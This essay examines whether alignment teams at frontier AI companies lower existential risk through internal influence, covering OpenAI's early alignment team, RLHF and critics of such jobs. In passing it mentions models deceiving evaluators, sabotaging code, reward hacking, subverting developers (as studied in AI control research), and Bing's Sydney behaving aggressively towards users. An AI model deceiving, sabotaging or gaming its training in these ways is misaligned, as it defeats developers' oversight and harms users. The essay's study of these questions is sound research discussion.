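# Do alignment teams inside AI companies reduce existential risk through internal influence?

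## The argument and its four mechanisms

An alignment team at an AI company works to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue what their developers intend. The best-known teams are at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Companies like these, which train the most capable general AI models, used to be called capabilities labs or AGI labs and are now more often called frontier AI companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most mental work. Most of the technical staff at these companies do capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems able to do more.

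Many people on alignment teams went into alignment because they fear existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AGI Safety & Alignment team at Google DeepMind, for example, describes itself as the company's main group working on technical approaches to that risk. These people work for companies whose main product they think could be catastrophic, so they need a reason to work there. One reason is that their research may make later systems safe. Another is that they change the company from within by talking to colleagues, running workshops, giving their view before a model is released, and making it easy for capabilities researchers to move into alignment work. If that is right, a company with an alignment team makes better decisions than it would without one, and some of those decisions affect existential risk.

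### Why the team sits inside the company

Part of the answer is commercial. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) starts from the observation that alignment work matters to a business as well as to safety. A model that does what its user wants is a better product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact, describes this method as an alignment technique that has also arguably sped up the whole field.

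A safety team may also help a company hire. In 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI to do basically the same job at Anthropic, and Fortune (2024) took the move as a sign that a visible commitment to safety could become a factor in the competition for AI talent.

Researchers have their own reasons for joining these teams. Bilal Chughtai listed his in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written in 2025 when he was about to join a safety team at a frontier AI company. He gives a lot of weight to access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and the systems for running big experiments. He also says that research done inside a company can influence an important model in fewer steps. An outside researcher has to hope that the people who train the model read the paper, find it convincing and act on it, while an inside researcher has a manager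 whose job includes making that case. Chughtai warns that this does not always work.

### Influence as distinct from research

Internal influence means a company's own staff changing what the company believes or does. It is easy to confuse with the value of the alignment team's research because the same people produce both.

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* distinguishes the alignment problem (how to build very powerful AI systems that are also safe) from the deployment problem (how to reduce the risk that somebody deploys dangerous systems even though the means to build safe ones exist). This distinction helps to separate a team's research from its influence inside the company. Research mostly bears on the alignment problem. A published technique can lower risk at any company that adopts it, even if its author works at a university. Influence mostly bears on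 the deployment problem, and works only where the team has colleagues to influence. One rough test is to imagine that the team had never published anything. If the company would still have released its models later, or with better safeguards, than it would have with no team at all, that difference is influence.

A safety technique protects people only if a company adopts it, and adoption usually needs someone inside who will push for it. Chughtai notes that most of the promising research agendas began outside the frontier AI companies, which adopted them later. His most recent example is AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. If good ideas can come from outside, getting the company to adopt them is one of the things only an insider can do.

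Both claims require estimating a team's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the team. Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, gives an example from research. Reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward by means its developers did not intend, increasingly interferes with capabilities too, so he expects companies to work on it regardless, mostly by patching training environments and watching the model's visible behaviour. He doubts that this work would necessarily have led them to inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. The same comparison applies to influence. If a company's lawyers would have delayed a release anyway, the alignment team's request for a delay had no counterfactual effect.

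### The four mechanisms

The argument below combines points from several authors, because no canonical text sets out all four mechanisms. Most of these authors were discussing a slightly different question, usually whether a particular person should take a particular job.

**Informal contact** is the ordinary talk of people who share an office. Derek Shiller described this mechanism in a February 2024 forum thread. The post that began the thread, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024), argued that safety researchers at the big companies help with products and make their employers look careful. Shiller did not agree that the work was merely ceremonial, but he thought even a ceremonial role might be worth taking, partly because he bet that capabilities researchers would take safety more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who worries about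 it than if they only talked to each other.

In this mechanism, alignment teams influence researchers and engineers, mostly on small decisions such as whether to report an odd result from a training run, spend another day on a test, or give an experimental model access to the internet. Risk falls if somebody catches a dangerous behaviour early because a colleague once described what it might look like. Researchers who are persuaded may also influence the company as a whole. An essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argues that so few people can build frontier models that they have unusual influence over their employers, and that they have less ego at stake than executives in changing their minds. If so, a company is harder to run recklessly when its researchers have come to share the alignment team's worry.

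Remmelt replied that safety staff can keep talking to their colleagues about extinction, but he could not see when they would put up any resistance. This seems to me the right objection. Changing a colleague's opinion over lunch doesn't reduce risk unless it also changes what the colleague does. Colleagues also influence safety staff, and a worried researcher may come away less worried.

**Internal workshops** deliberately expose many employees at once to safety concerns they might otherwise hear about only by chance over lunch. An alignment team might show product managers a model deceiving its evaluators, or teach engineers how to notice when a model has begun to sabotage their code. Workshops can influence a team's routines, such as which tests it runs on every model, which results require it to stop, and whom it calls. These routines can last even after the person who proposed them loses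 enthusiasm.

Less has been written about workshops than about the other three mechanisms, and most of the support for them is indirect. The AI safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named spreading a safety mindset through AI research as one of the main ways to prevent a disaster, alongside technical solutions, regulation and basic science. Workshops could also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that arguing badly for caution can do harm, because listeners may conclude that no good arguments exist.

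**Pre-release consultation** is any step at which an alignment or safety team gives its view before the company releases a model or puts it to use internally. Here the team influences executives directly, and the decision has a date: release now, release later, release to fewer people, add a safeguard, or keep the model in the building. This is the most direct of the four routes to lower risk, since a dangerous model that nobody deploys cannot do much damage. (Internal use counts as deployment for this purpose. A model can do harm from inside the company's own network.)

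Much depends on how much authority the team has. In *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers a bleak case in which ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously and the rest of the company pays it lip service. The ten have little political capital, and the best they can do is make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Whatever they introduce must use few resources and hardly slow anybody else down, or colleagues will undo it. Shlegeris still thinks that ten really thoughtful people in this position could substantially reduce the risk.

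Several commenters thought Shlegeris was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost all useful safety measures affect other people's work, but later allowed that checking records of internal use after the fact might be a partial exception. Shlegeris imagined the ten people with 3% of the company's computing power. The same commenter guessed about 0.3%, but granted that useful safety work is possible even with that. Another commenter pointed out that a company can keep its divisions so separate that the safety staff never learn what the risky projects are doing, and so can't be consulted about them.

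**Transfer** is the movement of capabilities staff into alignment work. An alignment team can influence what a researcher who has begun to have doubts works on next. Moving to a team at the same company is easier than leaving because the researcher can keep their high pay and the shares they receive only after further years of service. 80,000 Hours describes these as "golden handcuffs" that keep people at frontier AI companies after they think they should go. In principle, the move reduces risk in two ways, because capabilities work loses a skilled person and alignment work gains one.

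When a researcher transfers from capabilities to safety, capabilities work loses little if the company quickly hires an equally good replacement. 80,000 Hours doubts that replacement is so easy, since high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. Chughtai reports that many more people want to join the safety teams than the teams have room for, so the transfer may only take the place of an outside applicant. Companies can also move people away from safety work. Remmelt stresses that managers can assign a safety researcher to work the researcher never signed up for, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for jobs aimed at catastrophic risk.

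These mechanisms support one another. Executives are more likely to listen to someone their engineers already trust, and engineers are more likely to ask to transfer to a team whose members they know.

### How much weight its defenders put on influence

Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI largely to help start an alignment effort. In 2021, a few months after he left, someone asked him whether people interested in alignment should still apply there, and he was fairly enthusiastic. He said that strong teams trying to align the best current models learn what the work takes in practice and build "social capital." He valued this for two reasons. First, humanity might fail at alignment because people do a poor job when time is short, even if the problem is not especially hard, and he thought an experienced team was the best remedy for that. Second, if the problem does need big new ideas, somebody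 will have to test them on real systems and adopt them.

On Christiano's view, influence is a means to an end. Social capital is worth having because the team will one day need others in the company to do something inconvenient quickly. A team could therefore be very valuable while showing almost no influence for years, because it would be building social capital for later use. This makes the view hard to test before that day comes, and a team with no influence can always use it as an excuse.

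80,000 Hours now gives less weight to internal influence as a reason to work at a frontier AI company than it did in 2023. In the original version of its advice, from June 2023, it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages of working there. It said that an employee could help guide the internal culture, but warned that anyone not very senior would probably not affect many specific decisions. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) says that the organisation decided to revise the advice in May 2024 because events of the past year had made it more concerned about such jobs. The revised text, still current apart from small changes, no longer lists shaping the company as an advantage. It says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there,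 though it can be a bonus for someone who plans to do good in other ways.

The remaining idea is that an employee can act as part of the organisation's "conscience", which 80,000 Hours thinks is more plausible at smaller companies. It advises employees who want to do this to spend almost all their working time doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. 80,000 Hours still strongly recommends some jobs at these companies, but mainly for the safety, security and policy work itself and for what people learn there.

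Chughtai's list shows a similar balance. His seven reasons for joining a safety team at a frontier AI company are access, a short route to impact, being close to the action, the quality of the safety research there, talented colleagues, career prospects, and the possibility that the world should want that company to be powerful. He mentions influence over release decisions only in passing, as one way unpublished work might still make a company's own systems safer.

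Chughtai took the job, although his list of reasons against it is longer than his list of reasons for it. He writes that important work happens outside the companies, that many others want the job, and that a junior researcher mostly advances somebody else's agenda. He adds that the companies limit what staff may say in public and whom they may work with, that there is a lot of bureaucracy, and that building AGI may be wrong in itself. He also expects a newcomer's views to drift towards those of the people nearby, and he warns of safetywashing, the use of safety work to make a company look more careful than it is. Another reason he lists is "It might be hard to influence the lab". He thinks a person may well shift the outlook of their own team but should expect far more difficulty with the organisation as a whole, and he cites the senior, safety-minded staff who left OpenAI in spring 2024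 after losing confidence in its leadership.

So the people who defend these jobs mostly don't cite influence as the reason. Holly Elmore, a critic of these jobs who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also writes in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) that the early advice to join these companies was mainly about making technical discoveries. She thinks that anyone who joins expecting to be the one who influences them is deluded. That conclusion is much stronger than the history supports, because the argument from influence could be sound even though few people gave it as their main reason.

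### The argument as a sum

It helps to write the argument out as arithmetic, because the disagreements then attach to particular terms. Take each decision the company faces that bears on existential risk. Let *h* be the chance that the people deciding hear the team, *c* the chance that they decide differently because they heard it, and *r* the amount of risk that the different decision removes. Then

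net reduction in risk = Σ (*h* × *c* × *r*) + *T* − *S* − *C* − *E*

where Σ means "add up over all the decisions". *T* is the risk that transfers remove. *S* is the risk the team adds by speeding up AI progress, and *C* is the risk it adds by lending the company credibility that the company has not earned. *E* is what the same people would have achieved had they worked elsewhere, for instance at a government institute or a nonprofit that tests models.

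This example uses invented numbers. A company will make ten releases, each with a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe. The executives hear the alignment team 80% of the time, and when they do, they change their decision 20% of the time. A changed decision halves the risk of that release, removing 0.05 percentage points. The team therefore reduces the total risk by 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08 percentage points.

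Suppose that the total risk from all AI companies is 5%, and that the team's presence raises it by a fiftieth, or 0.1 points, because alignment techniques make products more useful and useful products attract investment. Leaving aside transfers, credibility and other jobs, the team has then raised the risk by 0.02 points on net. If the executives had changed their decision 30% of the time, the team would have removed 0.12 points and lowered the risk by 0.02 points on net. The team breaks even if they change it 25% of the time.

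I use these figures to show where the argument is fragile, not as estimates. The benefit applies only to the company's own releases, which account for one point of risk in the example, while the added risk from speeding up the field applies to all five. A small acceleration can therefore cancel the benefit of a team that is often persuasive. But if the team raised total risk by only a hundredth, that would add 0.05 points, and a 20% rate would be enough. Nobody has a good figure for how much such a team raises total risk. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on net even when it speeds up the field, but says it is very controversial which research does. Influence can also spread beyond one company, which would enlarge the benefit. The same guide says that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023, a set of commitments linking safeguards to a model's abilities,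 seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies.

Two complications seem to me more serious than the exact numbers. First, *c* has to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. Say the executives change course 30% of the time after hearing the team, but in half of those cases a journalist or a regulator would have forced the same change. Then *c* is 15%, the team removes 0.06 points instead of 0.12, and the net effect is harmful again.

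The other complication is that a team may prevail on low-risk decisions and lose on high-risk ones. The total risk from the ten releases could still be 1%, with nine carrying 0.02% each and the last carrying 0.82%. The last release probably also has the most money at stake. If the executives listen to the team as before on the nine but ignore it on the tenth, the team removes about 0.014 percentage points of risk instead of 0.08. Its members may still sincerely feel influential, because the executives listened to them on most releases.

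The comparison for *E* depends on who is choosing. Shiller asked Remmelt whether he would prefer that nobody at these companies worked on safety, or that the companies hired less capable or less worried people for the same posts. A company chooses between having a team and having none, while an applicant who turns down a post is usually replaced by the next applicant, who may be nearly as good. Shlegeris accordingly advises unhappy safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. He sees much less value in one more such person at Anthropic, where many colleagues would already try to implement reasonable safety measures.

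Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in November 2025, separates his own effect from the company's. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, but that whether he should work there depends more on whether his working there would be good. He also worries that taking the job signals more endorsement of the company than he feels, which is the term *C* from one employee's perspective.

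### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for influence through informal contact would be a decision that someone attributes to a conversation with the alignment team, preferably someone with no reason to flatter the team. Surveys of staff opinion would help if they compared people's views before and after they began working near the team. Comparing staff who know the alignment researchers with staff who don't would show much less, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to seek the researchers out. It would count against the mechanism if the alignment researchers had moved towards their colleagues' views over the same period.

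The test of a workshop's influence is whether the people who came work differently a few months later. For example, they might have added a check to the standard set, begun applying a threshold without prompting, or stopped a training run. The change should also be one the company had not already planned. Attendance figures show very little about either condition.

Consultation should be the easiest mechanism to trace, because it concerns decisions made on specific dates. Tracing it requires knowing what the executives planned before they heard the team, what the team advised, and what the company then released. Disagreements are the most informative cases, because a team that approves what the company already planned to do has not changed the outcome. A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, can show that tests took place and what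 they found, but readers usually cannot tell from it whether anyone had intended to act differently. A delay, a withdrawn feature or a cancelled release is better evidence, unless a competitor, court or embarrassing news story explains it equally well.

The evidence on transfers comes mostly from counting them, and the count has to include people who went from alignment to capabilities. It should also record whether the company refills the vacant posts. If a researcher leaves the group that trains the next model to work on alignment, and the company fills the vacancy within a month, the gain is whatever that researcher adds to alignment beyond what the person who would otherwise have been hired there would have added.

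## OpenAI's first alignment team, to 2022

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and set out to train AI systems on people's judgements of how the systems behaved. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017 and in 2018 started a larger team to do the same with language models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the group, which OpenAI called the Reflection team and later renamed the Alignment team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 and Jan Leike succeeded him. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with a method that these people had spent five years developing.

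By then the alignment researchers had worked alongside capabilities researchers long enough to change some minds. They had also made OpenAI's models much easier to sell. Any assessment of the team has to weigh its influence on colleagues against this commercial effect.

### What an employee saw in August 2022

Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) is the fullest description of the company at this time. He published it that August, while he worked there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft, though Hilton wrote that the decision to publish and the opinions were his own.

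He estimated that about 100 research staff worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, which gave alignment about a fifth of the researchers. The three groups made up about half the organisation. The count depends on the definition of alignment, and a critic who thought several of the team's main projects mostly improved the product guessed that the equivalent of about ten people worked full-time on safety.

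Several things in Hilton's account look like internal influence. At recent all-hands meetings, leaders had told staff that safety work would have to grow and encouraged them to learn about alignment. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had started spending half his time on safety. Only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, but some others had come to care about it since joining. Some capabilities researchers were looking for ways to help with alignment, some supported the work but thought it was outside their expertise, and some thought it was too early to do anything useful.

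The speeches at all-hands meetings are weak evidence of the alignment team's influence. OpenAI had already promised in its Charter, a public statement of principles, to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Its leaders had accepted the basic worry years before these meetings. They also had a separate governance team advising them on existential risk, which could claim the same credit. Hilton does not report that anybody worked differently after the meetings.

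Sutskever's move is better evidence, because half of a chief scientist's time is a large commitment. Hilton gives no reason for the move. A commenter on his post told a second-hand story about someone very senior at OpenAI who had needed an explanation of inner alignment, the worry that training can leave a model with a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Another commenter thought they recognised the person, who they said now seemed to take the problem seriously. If the story is true, someone near the top of the company changed their mind because of argument. But neither commenter named the person or credited the alignment team with the explanation.

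The employees who became worried after joining best fit the mechanism of informal contact. But Hilton was giving his impressions, not survey results, and these employees had also spent their days at work watching language models improve, which might have worried them on its own. A useful test would compare capabilities researchers who worked near the alignment team with others who started with similar views but didn't work near it, but nobody seems to have done this.

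The team had a real say over its own projects, including WebGPT, a language model that used a web browser to answer questions. Critics thought it was reckless to apply reinforcement learning to a model with internet access. A participant in the internal discussions replied that the arguments that it was dangerous had seemed very weak, and that strong arguments would probably have stopped the project. The same person feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do other risky things even when the arguments against them were quite good.

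The team had less power over other people's projects. Leike, who headed the team, wrote that asking for extra resources was much easier than asking colleagues to stop doing something they were excited about. This suggests that he could expand alignment research but did not expect to hold back anyone else's work, which pre-release consultation would sometimes require.

In March 2026 Hilton added a note to his post saying that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He warned that the company and its leaders have "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". He still roughly endorsed a May 2024 retrospective on whether the claims had been accurate in 2022, although his views had since become somewhat more negative.

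What leaders told staff at all-hands meetings counts for much less as evidence if, as the note says, those leaders often mislead people. The note weakens the evidence from the number of alignment researchers and Sutskever's use of his time less, because neither depends on anyone's sincerity. It also bears on how long influence lasts. In 2022 Hilton expected OpenAI's leaders to change their minds about strategy if they saw clear enough evidence, and he called the company a great place to work on reducing existential risk. If the alignment team had gained lasting influence, more of that description would still have been true less than four years later.

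### The departure of Anthropic's founders

At the end of 2020, a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who became its chief executive, had led much of OpenAI's capabilities research and had also worked on alignment. In 2017, as Christiano's manager, he persuaded Christiano to collect feedback from real people straight away instead of simulating it first. Amodei's departure suggests that even concern about safety combined with a senior position was not enough to steer the company.

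Outsiders know only part of what the group tried to change. A former OpenAI employee wrote that many safety-focused staff pushed back on decisions that sped up AI progress, and that these disputes ultimately had something to do with many departures, though not directly with the writer's own. Another commenter, who said they might be totally wrong, described a large group of people, in many roles including engineering, who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and who disagreed strongly with the leadership about safety and other priorities. Hilton wrote that the split was more complicated than he could explain.

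The founders' silence is hard to interpret. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, guesses that most people in this first wave of departures had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI. If so, their lack of complaints is weak evidence of how the company had treated their advice.

On this evidence, the dissenters lost the arguments that mattered most to them. They were more senior than most alignment researchers ever become, yet they concluded that they would do better elsewhere. They may still have had some influence at OpenAI, which might have moved faster without their objections. A new company also offered them control that they could not have gained at OpenAI through persuasion. But anyone who defends internal influence has to explain why people with so much of it chose to leave.

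Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, had led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. According to Hilton, most of that research stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team stayed at OpenAI, but most of them moved on to other things. So Olah had greatly influenced what the company studied, but that influence largely ended when he left. Hilton also said that OpenAI largely left research directions to its researchers, which explains how Olah could have had this influence without the company's leaders coming to want the work enough to keep it going.

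The Reflection team fared better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had seven authors who were on the team at the time of the split. In August 2022 four of them still worked at OpenAI, and none worked at Anthropic. Hilton used these figures to correct the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic, but warned that they didn't give the full picture. They leave out people like Amodei, who cared about alignment and had power over the rest of the company. When such people left, OpenAI kept much of its alignment team but lost some of those best able to get others to listen to the team.

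### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The team's largest effect on OpenAI may have come through its research. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. A developer who wants a robot to scramble an egg, for example, would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensors, and the robot might find a way to score highly without making one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) linked this difficulty to the concern that powerful AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values. They proposed learning the reward from human feedback.

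The method, now usually called RLHF, runs in a loop. The system attempts a task, which in the 2017 experiments meant playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. The system then trains to maximise the predicted reward, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour.

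The reward model gives each moment a score. If *R₁* and *R₂* are the total scores of two clips, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(*R₁*) / (exp(*R₁*) + exp(*R₂*))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first clip scores one point higher, the chance rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

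Contractors took only three to five seconds over each comparison, and the experiments with real people each used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it would be hard to write a reward for that movement by hand.

Applying the method to language took longer than Christiano expected. He and Alec Radford tried it on an early language model in 2017, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Irving's team finished a first version in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues then applied it to summaries of posts from the website Reddit, for which they gathered almost 65,000 human comparisons. They also added a penalty:

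reward = *r* − β × log(*p*new / *p*old)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a summary, *p*new is the probability that the model in training would write that summary, and *p*old is the probability that it would have done so before this training began. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty lowers the model's score as it drifts towards text it would previously have been unlikely to write, because the reward model has seen few examples of such text and may score it inaccurately. People preferred summaries from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

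Some of the team then began to turn the method into a product. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which grew into a separate team. The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how it was trained. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, mostly ones that customers had sent to OpenAI, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

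Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing language models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

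"Alignment" here mostly means doing what the user asks. InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 and wrote less toxic text when the prompt asked it to be respectful. When asked for toxic text, however, it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The InstructGPT paper acknowledged that its approach didn't directly address problems that would arise only with systems more capable than people, but said that working on real models would help researchers prepare for them.

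OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for developers who used the company's language models. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. In November, it released ChatGPT, a newer model trained for conversation with the same general approach, which anyone could use through a simple web page.

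### Whether the team sped up the race

The objection is that, by OpenAI's own measurements, alignment researchers had found a cheap way to make a language model far more useful to customers. Useful models bring in revenue, which attracts investment, and competitors hurry to catch up. In the sum setting out the argument for influence, this is *S*, the risk that the team adds by speeding up AI progress.

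Christiano replied to this objection in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to the business, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone else would develop it. He thought safety researchers usually account for little of the progress in capabilities, because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up.

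He also doubted that slower progress would have helped much. Without RLHF, he thought, people would have underestimated AI systems' abilities for longer, and progress might have come more suddenly once they realised their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen when systems are close enough to dangerous that researchers can observe the problems directly. He thought the early work on RLHF was valuable, partly because several more ambitious alignment methods build on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone.

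A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the claim about the business baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT had succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot that imitated good conversations would have had much the same effect. He added that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work.

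The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that this was possible and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does. He attributed at least half of that effect, or at least four to eight weeks, to RLHF.

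Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a baseline that had learned only by imitating written demonstrations, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show that customers would have refused to pay for the simpler version. The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved aggressively towards users. He thought that Microsoft had trained it by imitation and that the result was not commercially viable. He was relying on another commenter's guess about the training, but if both claims were right, they would be strong evidence that RLHF mattered.

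The critic also noticed a tension in the defence. People who worked on RLHF had earlier told him that the work was worth doing because it might well not happen without them. They could not then say that its commercial effects would have happened anyway. If the team brought RLHF forward by a year, the sales and the safety research that builds on it also came a year earlier. A defender can still argue, roughly as Christiano does, that the earlier research was worth more than the earlier sales. He reckoned that a week's delay in 2018 would have gained little, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk.

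Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought the arrival of powerful AI forward by "a few days". He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI progress, but not among the top ten. He thought the main argument that the team had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all, which had little to do with RLHF. The most compelling reason he saw to doubt that the work had achieved much was that researchers could have waited. Most of the research that followed RLHF didn't work well on models like GPT-3, though he had expected methods such as debate to start working on much smaller ones.

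The critic worried more about competition. He thought ChatGPT had pushed Microsoft and Google into a race, that both were less careful than the companies then leading the field, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both were committed. Another commenter answered that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens smaller rivals. If the critic is right about the race, counting weeks understates the harm, because more companies now make decisions that an alignment team at OpenAI cannot influence.

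OpenAI's alignment team probably sped up the development of a commercially important technique, though somebody else would probably have developed it before long. Even a few weeks' acceleration is a considerable downside to weigh against the team's influence on company decisions, which nobody has managed to measure.

### The wider case against such teams

Some critics think the same pattern holds for alignment teams at every frontier AI company. Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons why technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic does more harm than good. First, he thinks safety researchers can't catch up, because engineers make models and their connections to the world more complex faster than anyone can learn to contain them. Second, techniques for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for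 building those capabilities. Third, competition changes the company around the researchers, as when OpenAI took on Microsoft as a partner, and long hours among well-paid colleagues make it harder for researchers to keep their judgement. Fourth, looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. If the first is right, technical safety research fails wherever people do it. The second is the argument about RLHF again, which is stronger for some projects than others. The last two are more specific to alignment teams inside companies.

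A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that working at such a company could be the best career step for some people, even in jobs outside safety. Another commenter argued that members of an organisation tend to come to share beliefs, so staff will take the idea that AI could kill everyone more seriously if some colleagues keep making a persuasive case for it. He added that if a worried applicant turns down the job, a less worried one will take it, and the company will use the safety work to look good either way. He also said a worried capabilities researcher might have more influence than an alignment researcher, because colleagues can easily dismiss someone whose whole job is safety.

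Remmelt answered that this reasoning treats each job as an isolated choice. He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations jointly stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice that something was wrong. He would rather see less talented people join the companies. If most qualified applicants refused, a company might struggle to hire good safety staff or to look responsible, but it might also have nobody who would object to a dangerous release.

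Joe Rogero tells software engineers who ask about working at a frontier AI company not to do it. He thinks most safety work at these companies either helps them keep building more powerful models or gives them an excuse to, while the hard problems of alignment remain. He cites RLHF as a breakthrough for marketable chatbots, and notes that developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving a model's performance. He credits the companies with some landmark research but thinks it is too little, too late.

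Rogero finds the argument from influence especially weak. To steer a company, an employee would have to gain a powerful position without coming to think as the company does, then push it against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He takes the departures from OpenAI as proof that people have tried this and lost. This is a good argument against expecting a new employee to slow the development of superhuman AI, but it is less convincing against smaller aims. Buck Shlegeris's ten cautious employees would try to add cheap safeguards that the company could tolerate, which doesn't require controlling its pace.

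Some readers made the charge of borrowed credibility, or safetywashing, against Hilton himself. One rewrote his 2022 post as a defence of the tobacco company Philip Morris, keeping much of the wording. Another thought the comparison unfair to Hilton but said the post had much the same effect as safetywashing, whatever his intentions, because it mostly corrected beliefs that hardly anyone held. Hilton replied that he worried communication would break down further between alignment researchers and the companies that might one day need to use their solutions. The critics' point looks stronger since his 2026 note. In 2022 he sincerely assured readers that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk, and some probably believed him because he worked on the problem.

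Job advertisements can lend credibility in the same way. In July 2024, after a second wave of safety staff had left OpenAI, Raemon called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing the company's vacancies on its job board. He accused OpenAI of manipulation and recklessness, and thought it had used the effective altruism movement, which 80,000 Hours belongs to, for free talent and publicity. He accepted that some people might do good there if they had a clear plan for keeping their own judgement, but he thought a job board was the wrong way to find them.

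The manager of the job board replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, and the board had recently limited its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He still thought these jobs worthwhile, because even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking to competitors, and good safety researchers could do important work there even if they had little political power and the company prioritised capabilities over safety. His case for the safety jobs relied on the value of the research and hardly at all on the researchers' influence over the company.

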